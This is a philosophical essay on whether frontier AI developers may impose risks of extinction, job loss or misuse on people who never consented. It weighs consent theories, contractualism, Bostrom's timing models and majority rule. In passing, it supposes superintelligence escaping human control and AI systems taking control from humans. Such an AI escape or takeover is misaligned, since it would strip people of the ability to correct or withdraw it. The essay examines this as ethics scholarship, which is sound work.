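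A patient's veto covers only her own body, whereas one person's veto over AI would settle the matter for everyone. That is a good reason not to give any individual such a veto. But a company that decides to go ahead also settles the matter for everyone, so the objection to individual vetoes gives no reason to leave the decision to OpenAI.

Hansson had other objections that don't depend on the veto. Asking for consent requires knowing whom to ask, and it is often impossible to say exactly whom a project will affect. Extinction is an exception because it would affect everyone, but nobody could list in advance the people who will lose their jobs or die in an AI-assisted attack. Most importantly, Hansson thought informed consent presents people with a finished proposal to accept or refuse, when they should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

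In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (2006), the philosopher Lotte Asveld points out that patients and doctors mostly agree about the aim of treatment, so a consent procedure mainly has to protect patients from deception and coercion. With a new technology, people often disagree about the aim itself. Opponents of the antennas for third-generation mobile phones, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concludes that technology calls for a more extensive procedure than medicine does, but one that gives each individual less power over the decision. A procedure for frontier AI that met her standard would have to go beyond a yes-or-no question about releasing one model and ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, how fast, and whether narrower systems could deliver the hoped-for cures with less danger.

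The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks that collective informed consent is possible despite the veto problem. He argues that a veto is sometimes appropriate even in collective decisions, and that where it isn't, each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, a landowner shouldn't be able to veto the use of land that means nothing to him if other people need it to survive. The proposal makes good sense for a factory, where people living downwind have more to lose than people in the next county. It helps less with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake, so everyone's say would be roughly equal and the procedure would look much like one person, one vote.

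Wong notes that philosophers still dispute whether consent by a group is genuine consent. If the right against risk belongs to each person, it is hard to see how it could be, because someone who takes part in a decision and is outvoted has not waived her right. Häggström gives up on informed consent for this kind of case and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require a well-informed electorate and elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns. He saw neither when he wrote in August 2025. Although he uses the word "consent", he is asking for democratic authorization.

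### Consent by conduct

Hansson allowed that informed consent might still apply to a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees. AI researchers probably come closest to giving it. Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the danger, so he could hardly complain that his employer had exposed him without his knowledge. Very few people are in his position, and anyone else's consent would have to be implied by something they have done.

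Wong describes two ways to infer implied consent. One is to find a technology of similar risk that people already accept, and the other is to look at what people are willing to buy. Both methods assume that people apply the same values inside and outside the market, that those values stay the same over time, and that experts can measure risk well enough to say which technologies are comparable. For frontier AI, there is no agreed probability of harm to compare, and no familiar technology that threatens everyone at once. Wong adds that implied consent can be criticized as technocratic, since experts could infer the public's consent without involving the public.

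MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, gives a more intuitive reason to believe in implied consent. People who drive in a city impose a risk of death on pedestrians who never explicitly agreed to it. MacLean admits he doesn't know how consent works here, but he thinks some sort of tacit consent must justify driving. But driving may be permissible for another reason, such as a fair exchange of risks, so the fact that it is permissible doesn't show that anyone consented. MacLean also says that when new technologies or disparities of power threaten consent, democratic governments regulate to restore it. If so, the case for presuming consent is especially weak for frontier AI, a new and lightly regulated technology controlled by a few very rich companies.

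People who use AI may have consented to its risks, as defenders of the companies could argue, but they cannot consent for everyone else. In October 2025 Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about one in ten of the people alive. Even if three billion people now used some AI product, five billion would be exposed to the risk without having used any.

Accepting a chatbot's terms of service does not amount to consenting to a risk of death from some later system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is one person's agreement to another's doing something to her under a certain description. The terms cover the user's data, her conduct and the company's liability, not that risk. Users haven't consented to it even by a very undemanding standard. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person needs to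 understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. A man who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter to his landlord understands none of these with regard to the risk of extinction.

A better argument for the companies is that subscriptions help pay to train the next model, so a subscriber who fears superintelligence is helping to build it. That may be a good reason for her to cancel, but paying doesn't amount to permission, just as taking a flight doesn't permit others to flood her house by warming the climate.

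Purchases are also weak evidence about whether people accept the risk. A roofer who takes the job because it pays better than office work has accepted some danger in return for money, since she could have avoided the danger by staying in the office. But a ChatGPT subscriber faces almost exactly the same risk of extinction whether she keeps her subscription or cancels it. Keeping it shows only that the product is worth its price to her, and she might gladly pay far more to have the danger removed.

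Silence can be consent. The political philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks up, everyone has agreed, because they knew he was asking, had time to reply and could easily have objected. The public's silence about AI, so far as the public has been silent, doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody asked for objections or set up a way of making them that would have required an answer.

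People often resist a danger when they know about it and have a way to obstruct it. Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991) describes how Michigan residents put nails and tacks on the roads to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle, and how Illinois townspeople dug trenches across the access roads to a landfill. In the ten years before she wrote, public opposition defeated about half of all attempts to find sites for oil refineries. Opponents of a landfill live near it and know which roads the lorries will use. A training run has no comparable group of neighbours, because it endangers people on the other side of the world as much as those next to the data centre, and most of the people endangered hear about the model only after it is finished.

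Industry spokesmen at the time blamed those protests on ignorance and mass paranoia. Shrader-Frechette thinks this is partly fair, because ignorance of science was widespread, but she doesn't think it explains most people's aversion to risks that others impose on them. AI companies will hear both informed and uninformed objections. But it would be unfair for them to count silence as consent while dismissing protest as hysteria, since then nothing the public did could count as a refusal.

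The last possibility is that people consent to frontier AI by staying in a society that allows it. John Locke held that anyone who enjoys a government's territory, even by travelling on its highways, tacitly consents to obey that government. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying there, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume's reply is even stronger against AI companies than against governments, because emigrating doesn't let anyone escape a risk of human extinction. Besides, Locke's traveller agreed to obey a government, which doesn't mean he agreed in advance to whatever private companies might do where no law applies.

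### People who cannot be asked

Roughly 30 per cent of the people alive are children, and the younger ones cannot consent to anything so serious. Their parents can often decide for them, but only within limits. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation that gives their daughter her best chance of living, but not to an equally dangerous experiment for the good of science. Research ethics also limits the net risk that researchers may impose on anyone who cannot consent. So parents' consent would help justify the risks of frontier AI only if taking them were good for the child. That might be true for a child with an incurable cancer, if AI could lead to a cure in time. But a healthy six-year-old has perhaps eighty years to lose, and if developers took ten years longer to build safer systems, she would still be young when the cures arrived.

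Many adults are capable of consenting but have never had the chance, because no one has told them about the risk. Some two billion people don't use the internet, and many who do have presumably never heard that some AI researchers think their work could kill everyone. Companies and governments could inform these people and then ask for their consent.

Shrader-Frechette argues that the people most exposed to a danger are often the least able to give valid consent to it. People with education, money and other choices can refuse to live beside a waste dump, so the dump tends to end up beside people who lack all of these, and whose consent is less valid for that reason. Extinction would affect rich and poor alike, but the other harms from AI would fall unequally. A clerk in Manila who loses her job to AI has had even less chance than a programmer in San Francisco to learn about that risk beforehand,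 and she has less to fall back on.

Poor people can consent to risk. When the Mescalero Apache of New Mexico proposed to host a nuclear waste store, some opponents said the offer amounted to bribing a poor community. Sachs, in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, agrees that the proposal deserved opposition but finds the bribery argument particularly weak and much of the case against the proposal paternalistic. An article on siting nuclear waste in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* similarly recommends that a community decide for itself and negotiate benefits that leave it better off, as long as the compensation isn't coercive. Consent depends on whether a community can afford to say no and whether its refusal would be effective. If a community refuses a waste store, the waste has to go somewhere else, but no AI company has given the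 clerk in Manila a similar chance to refuse.

Future people cannot be asked. Shrader-Frechette counts the failure to obtain their informed consent among the ethical faults of burying nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for more than ten thousand years. She thinks the problem is solvable in principle, though probably at a prohibitive cost. The philosopher Martin Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks it is confused to talk about their consent at all.

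Gunderson is writing about genetic changes that descendants would inherit. People who don't exist yet can neither give nor withhold consent, and they can't consent later, because consent has to come before the act it permits. If a thief takes a car and the owner later decides that he doesn't mind, it was still theft, and the owner has only forgiven it. The same applies to people alive today. Developers might hope that people will be glad of the gamble once AI has cured their diseases, but that gratitude would be approval after the fact. If the gamble ended in extinction, nobody would be left to object.

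Gunderson also argues that only people who can consent have a right not to be treated without consent, which is why doctors may treat small children. It would be absurd to refuse to prevent Tay-Sachs, a devastating inherited disease, because the future child hadn't agreed. He rejects the idea that someone alive today could consent as a proxy for future people. A proxy has to know what the person would have wanted, and nobody knows what people will value several generations from now. For example, some people might not want a better memory because there are things they would rather forget.

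If Gunderson is right, developers don't need the consent of future people and couldn't get it, but that doesn't entitle them to ignore those people. A doctor who cannot get a child's consent has to act in the child's interest, and Gunderson thinks people living now have a comparable duty to act so that later generations can reason and act as moral agents. Letting AI systems take control from humans might well violate that duty. Causing human extinction would not violate it in the same way, because there would be no later people to wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss to anyone.

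Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, argues that discussions of future generations often go wrong because they consider only total welfare and ignore people's rights and the conditions for proxy consent. This is in effect a reply to views like Gunderson's. The disagreement may make little difference in practice, because a proxy who is allowed to accept only what is good for the people she represents will make much the same decisions as someone who acts in their interest.

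Shrader-Frechette recommends storing nuclear waste for a century above ground, where people can monitor and retrieve it. This puts more of the burden on the generation that produced the waste and leaves later generations free to choose something better. Gunderson could accept the same reasoning without supposing that future people consent to anything. Applied to AI, it favours steps that people can undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one it has published for anyone to download, and a superintelligence that has escaped human control might be impossible to withdraw.

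## Would reasonable people accept the risk if asked?

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking, and the usual explanation is that almost anyone in the victim's place would want the operation. AI developers cannot ask small children, future people or billions of adults, but they could similarly argue that these people would accept the risk if asked. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, which Wong considers for climate engineering along with explicit and implied consent.

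The standard objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that people aren't bound by agreements they never made. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in the 1970s with the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew it was valuable. If he learns its value on Tuesday, nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

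Hypothetical consent can justify operating on an unconscious accident victim because he will die otherwise and cannot answer, but this permission ends when he wakes up. It also depends on what he himself would want. If he carries a card refusing blood transfusions, a doctor who gives him blood wrongs him, even though most people would accept the transfusion. So a developer who claims hypothetical consent might mean that each person would agree to the risk, given her own values, or that a reasonable person would. The first claim is probably false of millions of people, and most adults could be asked. The second may be true, but a reasonable person's hypothetical agreement doesn't waive anyone's actual rights.

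Hypothetical consent makes more sense as a test of people's reasons for refusing a risk. A risk can be justified to someone who never agreed to it if she could not reasonably refuse it. If she could, she has a serious objection, and whoever imposes the risk owes her an answer. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built contractualism, a general theory of right and wrong, on this idea.

### Justifying a risk to each person

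Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two rules for deciding whether someone could reasonably reject a principle. Only individuals' reasons count, so nobody may add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Bob has a stronger reason to reject a rule that permits the killing than any one of the ten million has to reject a rule that forbids it, so killing him is wrong.

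Contractualism gives everyone something like a veto, but only on grounds that other people would have to respect. This solves much of the veto problem, since someone who holds out for money has no reasonable objection. But the test is hard to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed, and contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects before it is taken (the *ex ante* view) or by what happens to the people it harms (the *ex post* view).

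Johann Frick, a defender of the ex ante view, illustrates the dispute with a virus that will kill a million children unless officials choose a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the choices:

- The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About a thousand will die, but nobody can say which.
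- The third cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail a thousand whom doctors can already name, because of their genes.

Frick would choose the second vaccine. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, the first vaccine is worth 8 out of 10 to a child and the second is worth 9.99. Anyone choosing for one child would pick the second, and the same is true for each of the million. Even if a child dies, officials can truthfully tell the parents that they did what was best for that child on the information they had. They could not say this to the parents of the thousand children doomed by the third vaccine. An ex post contractualist would choose the first vaccine, because some child given the second is practically certain to die, and that child will lose far more than the use of a leg.

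The ex post view seems to forbid too much. Aaron James, who also takes the ex ante side, objects that complaints of death would always outweigh other complaints. Endörfer discusses aeroplanes that occasionally shed parts onto people who never fly. If ten million people live under the flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury, about ten will be hurt, and each will lose more than any traveller would lose by staying at home. The ex post view seems to rule out aviation, though Endörfer argues that compensating the victims can make it much less restrictive. The ex ante view permits flying but does not easily explain what a farmer is owed when debris takes off his arm, because it counts only the tiny risk he faced beforehand and so can support only a tiny payment.

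Rüger objects to the ex ante view with the case of a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which has weaker glass. You can choose whether he shoots dead the hostage in the weak box or fires at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but leave them slightly disfigured. If you can see who is in the weak box, the ex ante and ex post views both tell you to spare her life. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and all of them have better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is in it. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that killing permissible. Scanlon, by contrast, first held the ex post view and later changed his position, crediting Frick.

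*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) argues that the strength of a person's complaint about a risk depends on whether the victim is already fixed when someone takes the risk. In a case borrowed from Michael Otsuka, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who she is, but she is already certain to die, so on Steuwer's view her complaint counts in full. If an indeterministic roulette wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be doomed in advance, and each Californian would have only a tiny complaint.

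Many of the people who will lose their jobs to AI are probably in a similar position to that Californian, because their occupations already make them vulnerable. Even ex ante contractualists would have to take their losses seriously. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) argues from an ex ante view that regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Regulators could meet this condition by requiring strict safety standards or by passing some of the benefits to those who would otherwise lose, for example through a tax on AI companies that supports displaced clerks. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would be more like the unlucky children under the second vaccine, and the dispute between the two views matters most for them.

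### When the same outcome would strike everyone

The dispute matters much less for extinction. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and the chance that anybody dies this way is also 10 per cent. The ex post view gives a future victim's complaint full weight because there will almost certainly be a victim, but here there is a 90 per cent chance that there won't be one. Endörfer notes that in such cases even ex post contractualists might discount the complaint by its improbability. Both views would then give each person the same objection to a 10 per cent chance of death.

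Suppose instead that a technology gave each of eight billion people a separate 10 per cent chance of dying. Almost certainly, about 800 million people would die, and the ex post view would give their complaints full weight. On that view, the objection to this technology is therefore stronger than the objection to a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people would consider the chance of killing everyone worse, because 800 million deaths would leave a civilization that could recover.

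Neither view treats the extinction gamble as any worse for endangering eight billion people rather than one. Contractualists refuse to add up complaints, which protects Bob from the ten million but also makes the number of people endangered irrelevant. Scanlon can say that his theory covers only what people owe to one another, and that there are other reasons to care about humanity's survival. But then imposing a risk of extinction could pass his test and still be wrong.

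The test is still hard to pass. A one-in-ten chance of death is a far heavier burden than living under a flight path, and only a very large benefit to the person who bears it could justify it to her. Some defenders of AI think it offers such a benefit.

### Longer lives as a reason to accept

The most developed argument is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only what would be good for people now alive. He likens building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He thinks superintelligence could bring that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

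His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it then raises a person's expected remaining years whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

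This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Both figures are far above the 10 per cent that Hubinger fears.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a fifth of what remains each year. Under his basic formula, the best delay is about three years, by which time the risk would be about 10 per cent. If the risk started at 10 per cent, the best delay would be only about five weeks. In his more elaborate models, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favours building the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He stresses that none of this is a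 policy recommendation, partly because a badly managed pause could drive the work underground or into the military.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position, which he thinks Bostrom is arguing for, abhorrent in present circumstances, though at 58 he is old enough to gain more than most people from an early success. When readers debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that counting life-years leaves out other things ordinary people value. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that counting life-years may be just one part of a more plausible view, and is worth studying separately for that reason.

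Bostrom remarks that his *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Under the simple model, a launch would then be acceptable even if it was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity at once, provided the rest lived 1,400 years. Before anyone knew who would survive, each person's expected years would rise from 40 to 56. Hardly anyone would call such a launch permissible. An ex post contractualist can explain why, since most people would lose everything, but an ex ante contractualist has much the same trouble here as with the opaque boxes. So a gain in everyone's expected years is not enough on its own to justify gambling with their lives.

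The gamble is also more attractive if we count only people now alive than if we count humanity as a whole. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### A simplified example

Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. Suppose that success adds 20 healthy years to everyone's life, failure kills everyone immediately, and each person knows how long she would otherwise live and cares only about her own years. Someone with *L* years left gains expected years of life by accepting the gamble if the risk of failure is below 20 ÷ (*L* + 20). The numbers are invented and the case is much simpler than the real one.

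| Years left | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | The same for a cautious person | Highest risk worth taking, if waiting ten years would cut it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 15 | 57% | 47% | 4% |
| 8 | 71% | 60% | 71% |

Younger people have more years of life to lose, so someone with 60 years left should refuse a 40 per cent risk that someone with 15 years left should take. Both would accept a 10 per cent risk if the only alternative were never to build the technology.

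The second column of risks allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, although the expected number of years is the same as if they refused. Bostrom models this caution by counting each additional year of life for somewhat less than the one before, and the column uses the rate he takes from health economics. This lowers the limits without changing the overall pattern. Some people are far more cautious and would not risk death for any number of extra years, and it is hard to see why that would be unreasonable.

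Concern for family brings the limits on the risk people would accept closer together. If a grandmother with 15 years left cares about the life of a granddaughter with 60 as much as her own, her limit falls from 57 to 35 per cent. If the granddaughter cares equally about her grandmother, her limit rises from 25 to 35 per cent. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across the population. That may be right for love between people now alive, but anyone who also wants there to be people in 200 years has a reason to accept less risk, and there is no comparable reason to accept more.

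A slower and safer path changes the results most. The last column supposes that developers could wait ten years and cut the risk to 5 per cent. Someone with 60 years left, who would have accepted a 25 per cent risk if the alternative were never developing the AI, should then refuse anything above about 4 per cent. The limit for someone with 15 years left falls from 57 per cent to about the same level, because both people can wait and still gain the extra years. Someone with eight years left would die during the wait, so her limit stays the same. Whether people would accept a risk has no definite answer until they know the alternatives, so Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies to hypothetical consent as much as to actual consent.

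Bostrom's model gives more weight to the cost of waiting, partly because of a questionable assumption that everyone has the same 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is lower because most people alive are not old. Using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the recommended delay in the earlier example from about three years to more than eight, and lowers the risk at launch from about 10 per cent to 3 per cent. This overcorrects somewhat, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but during a short delay annual deaths would be much closer to 62 million than to 200 million.

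### Could everyone give the same answer?

Suppose the risk today is 10 per cent and the other assumptions stay the same. A child with 80 years left loses 5.5 expected years if developers go ahead now rather than wait, while a woman with one year left loses almost 18 expected years if they wait. Contractualists compare individual complaints, not the number of people who have them, so the woman's complaint seems to prevail, even though more than nine in ten people now alive would probably survive the ten-year wait. People who think the case for slowing down is obvious should take her complaint seriously, because a delay might deprive her of a life she could have had.

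The child still has two good replies. First, the woman would die of her illness, whereas the child would die because of something the developers did. Contractualists can count that difference because they let people object to the kind of conduct a principle permits as well as to its results. Second, the woman's benefit is much less certain than the example assumes. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. Even if all goes well, a woman with one year left may well die before any cure reaches her. A man with eight years left has a stronger case because he is more likely to live until a cure arrives.

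People with very different prospects could probably agree in some cases. Most could agree to refuse a 75 per cent risk of death in return for 20 more years of life, because anyone with at least seven years left would lose expected years by accepting, although the woman with one year left would gain. Nearly everyone has reason to accept a tiny risk that waiting would not reduce. Between these extremes, a person's answer depends on her age, her health, whom she loves, how much she minds gambling, and whether she finds LeCun or Hubinger more believable. A developer could remove some of the disagreement by giving everyone the same information, but the child and the dying woman would still have different interests, and each could reasonably insist on her own answer.

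## Can a majority authorize a risk that others refuse?

The child with 80 years left to live and the woman with one can reasonably insist on different answers about frontier AI, but they cannot both have their way. People usually settle disagreements by voting when argument cannot resolve them. Gosepath (2001), in *Comment on Rainer Forst's “The Rule of Reasons”*, treats this as an important difference between democracy and hypothetical consent. He argues that a theory based on what everyone could agree to neglects dissent, and so cannot explain majority rule, which exists to deal with dissent.

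Suppose the child's parents vote to wait and lose. They may still think that going ahead is unjust, but that it should happen because the majority chose it. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, argues that these views are consistent, because the first is about the policy and the second is about the procedure. This explains how the parents could accept the result, but not why they must. It also leaves open whether accepting it means only that they may not obstruct the developers, or also that they have no complaint if their daughter dies.

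### Why a vote might bind the people who lose it

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives one of the fullest answers, summarized in his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He starts from the idea that a society's laws should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about which laws would do that, and each person has a strong interest in having others respect her judgement. So people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, a requirement Christiano calls public equality. It is not enough for a wise ruler to treat them as equals by his own judgement. An equal vote meets the requirement, because a voter who hates the result can still see that her vote counted for as much as her neighbour's.

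On this view, a parent who sabotaged a data centre after losing a fair vote on AI would be putting her own judgement above everyone else's, and so would a company that secretly trained a model after a fair vote had forbidden it.

David Estlund, another American philosopher, thinks fairness alone can't create a duty to obey, since a coin toss would also treat everyone equally. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedures behind them tend to do better than chance, especially at avoiding disasters such as war and famine. To explain how people who never agreed to obey could have this duty, he introduces what he calls normative consent.

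Manson retells Estlund's main example in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*. After a plane crash, an experienced flight attendant tells the uninjured passengers that she can save the injured if everyone does as she says, and one passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger's refusal is wrong and therefore void, just as consent is void when it is obtained by threats or lies. On this view, the passenger has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.

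Manson doubts that consent has anything to do with the passenger's duty to obey. If someone forces a man to turn down a contract, his refusal is void, but that doesn't mean he has signed. If the passenger must obey whether he agrees or not, his agreement makes no difference. It is simpler to say that he had a duty to help all along.

A defender of AI could borrow Estlund's idea and argue that it is wrong to refuse a risk that might save tens of millions of lives a year, so refusals don't count. But a parent who would rather wait ten years for a safer system seems to do nothing wrong. Manson also distinguishes the duty to obey that Estlund's passenger acquires from the permission that an organ donor gives. A flight attendant may order the passenger to carry a stretcher, but it doesn't follow that she may take his kidney. Endangering someone requires the donor's kind of permission, so showing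 that people have a duty to obey would not be enough to justify imposing the risk on them.

A. John Simmons, who gave the example of the silent meeting, is sceptical of all such accounts. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) and later work, he argues that a state gets authority over a person mainly through that person's consent, and that hardly anyone has consented. Even a well-run democracy therefore lacks the authority it claims over most of its citizens. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff went further. After years of failing to find a justification for state authority, he concluded that there was none.

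Simmons accepts that people must still do what some laws require. Murder would be wrong without a statute, and a state may stop a murderer who never agreed to its laws. If Simmons is right, a parliament may likewise forbid AI companies from gravely endangering people, because the companies already have a duty not to. But it cannot authorize them to do so, because its permission would not release them from what they owe to anyone who refused the risk.

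Few people are willing to be this sceptical, since they would also have to say that passing a tax does not in itself oblige an outvoted taxpayer to pay it. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state enforces but that do not morally bind its subjects, and considers whether a law's democratic origin can close some of these gaps. Someone who takes this approach can hold a position in between, accepting that a majority can set tax rates but still asking whether it can impose a one-in-ten chance of death.

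### What a majority may not do

Philosophers who believe in democratic authority also think it has limits. Christiano derives these limits from public equality itself. If a majority knowingly strips some citizens of the vote or of freedom of conscience, it no longer treats them as equals, and its decision loses the authority that equal treatment gave it. The rights he protects include an equal vote, freedom of conscience, association and expression, privacy, and a minimum income or its equivalent.

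Another democratic theorist, Corey Brettschneider, thinks that a democratic decision always keeps some weight, even when a court is right to overturn it. Christiano replies with the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If the majority's decision had weight, such a small wrong could hardly outweigh it, yet the decision should clearly be overturned. He concludes that the wrong cancels the decision's authority.

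A chance of death for everyone may not cross Christiano's line. The residents with explosives under their street could say that the town treated them as inferiors, but a risk of extinction falls on everybody, including the legislators and their children, so imposing it treats nobody as inferior. On his account, a parliament that openly accepted a 10 per cent chance of extinction for medical progress might therefore keep its authority.

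One good objection to this is that dead people cannot vote. If barring one citizen from one election voids a decision, it is odd that a one-in-ten chance of ending all elections does not. A follower of Christiano could answer that the barred citizen loses her vote for certain and by design, whereas extinction would be an unlikely accident. They could add that his limit covers only clear and knowing violations, and that the violation is not publicly clear while informed people disagree as widely as LeCun and Hubinger do. This answer works for a legislator who honestly sides with LeCun, but much less well for one who privately believes Hubinger and votes yes.

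The other objection is that people have claims besides equality. Suppose a parliament votes to draw one of ten tickets. If the ticket is black, everyone dies, and otherwise everyone becomes rich. The vote is equal and so is the danger, but an outvoted mother can still say that the others had no right to stake her daughter's life. Her complaint is better explained by a right against risk than by public equality, which doesn't account for it. Christiano leaves room for such a right. He says that he concentrates on the limits that come from democracy's own foundations and that other principles may set further limits.

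Estlund's account raises a different doubt. Democracies have a long record with war and famine, which is some evidence that they handle these problems better than chance would, but they have no record with superintelligence. Companies have none either, so this is more a reason for modesty about everyone's competence than a reason to let OpenAI decide.

### Risks that democracies already impose

If one person could veto any risk of death, there would be no roads. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and many of them are pedestrians and cyclists who might have voted against cars. Hardly anyone thinks that one such voter should have been able to close the roads. But the yearly risk to each person is small, and voters can adjust it. The United States Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974, mainly to save fuel, and repealed it in 1995. People who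 thought either decision was wrong could see its results and campaign against it.

Compulsory vaccination is closer to the AI case, because the state requires people to take a medical risk they have explicitly refused. In 1902 Henning Jacobson, a pastor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused a smallpox vaccination that the city had ordered during an outbreak. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1905. Smallpox killed up to three in ten of the people who caught it, while the vaccine later killed one or two in every million people who received it for the first time. The majority imposed a small risk to reduce a much larger one, which Jacobson could have passed on to his neighbours. He could also still refuse the vaccine by paying a five-dollar fine.

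In arguing for accepting a 2 per cent risk, Aaronson in effect treats AI as a vaccine of this kind. His argument does not support imposing the risk for wealth or convenience.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for a new technology with a small chance of disaster. A West German reactor-safety specialist, writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency, recalled that the country's early licensing hearings were peaceful because the public hardly noticed them. Developers submitted finished plans, and the public could not influence the decision. So the first reactors had legal approval but little authorization from the people living near them.

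The public did get a say later. Austria had already finished its reactor at Zwentendorf when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the plant never opened. German opponents of nuclear power lost for decades, but parliament voted in 2011 to phase it out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The closures could not undo everything, because the waste is still there.

Conscription is the precedent most favourable to a majority that wants to impose a large risk. Britain began to conscript men in 1916, and about 12 per cent of the British soldiers who served in the First World War died, which is in the range of Hubinger's estimate. But the men faced a danger that already existed, and the law allowed for conscientious objection. Nor did the parliament that passed it give people an equal voice, since no women and only about three in five men had been able to vote in its election.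 Anyone who thinks the conscripts had a grievance is unlikely to want to use their treatment as a model. Someone who thinks the war justified conscription can reply that a country may demand grave risks in an emergency, but then has to show that going without superintelligence is an emergency.

### A decision that could end all later decisions

People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. Hillel Levin, writing about the US Constitution, describes staggered elections and freedom of speech as ways to keep decisions reversible, so that losers have the tools to become winners. Carlos Closa, discussing secession, similarly argues that majority rule assumes majorities and minorities are not permanent and will re-form after each vote.

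One argument against authorizing a risk of extinction by majority vote is that the losers' duty to go along with a decision depends partly on their chance to reverse it. If the decision leads to extinction, nobody can reverse it, and if it leaves AI systems in control, any survivors may no longer be able to decide anything. So the losers lack one of their usual reasons to go along. For the same reason, many people think a majority may elect a bad president but not a dictator for life.

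Irreversibility alone cannot be the objection to majority authorization, because parliaments already make irreversible decisions when they flood valleys or send soldiers to their deaths. Extinction or a permanent loss of control is different because it would also remove the people or institutions that would learn from the mistake.

A defender of majority rule can make the strong reply that refusing can be irreversible too. If people die while a country waits for safer AI, reversing the vote later will not help them. The woman with one year left could say that a majority for delay has taken away her last chance. Refusal might even end democracy, if a dictatorship built superintelligence first or a catastrophe struck that AI could have prevented. Britain risked its democracy by fighting in 1939, but not fighting would have risked it too. A vote to go ahead also does not abolish the next election.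 Even on Hubinger's figure, there is a good chance that it takes place, with the losers free to stand again.

I think this reply defeats any claim that a majority can never authorize an irreversible risk, but it does less to show that the two choices are alike. A delay is terrible for the woman who dies during it, but it leaves an electorate that can look at the results and change its mind next year, whereas a failed launch would leave no electorate at all. The argument about a rival dictatorship succeeds only if refusing would bring a comparable danger, which is an empirical claim that needs support, not a general truth about voting.

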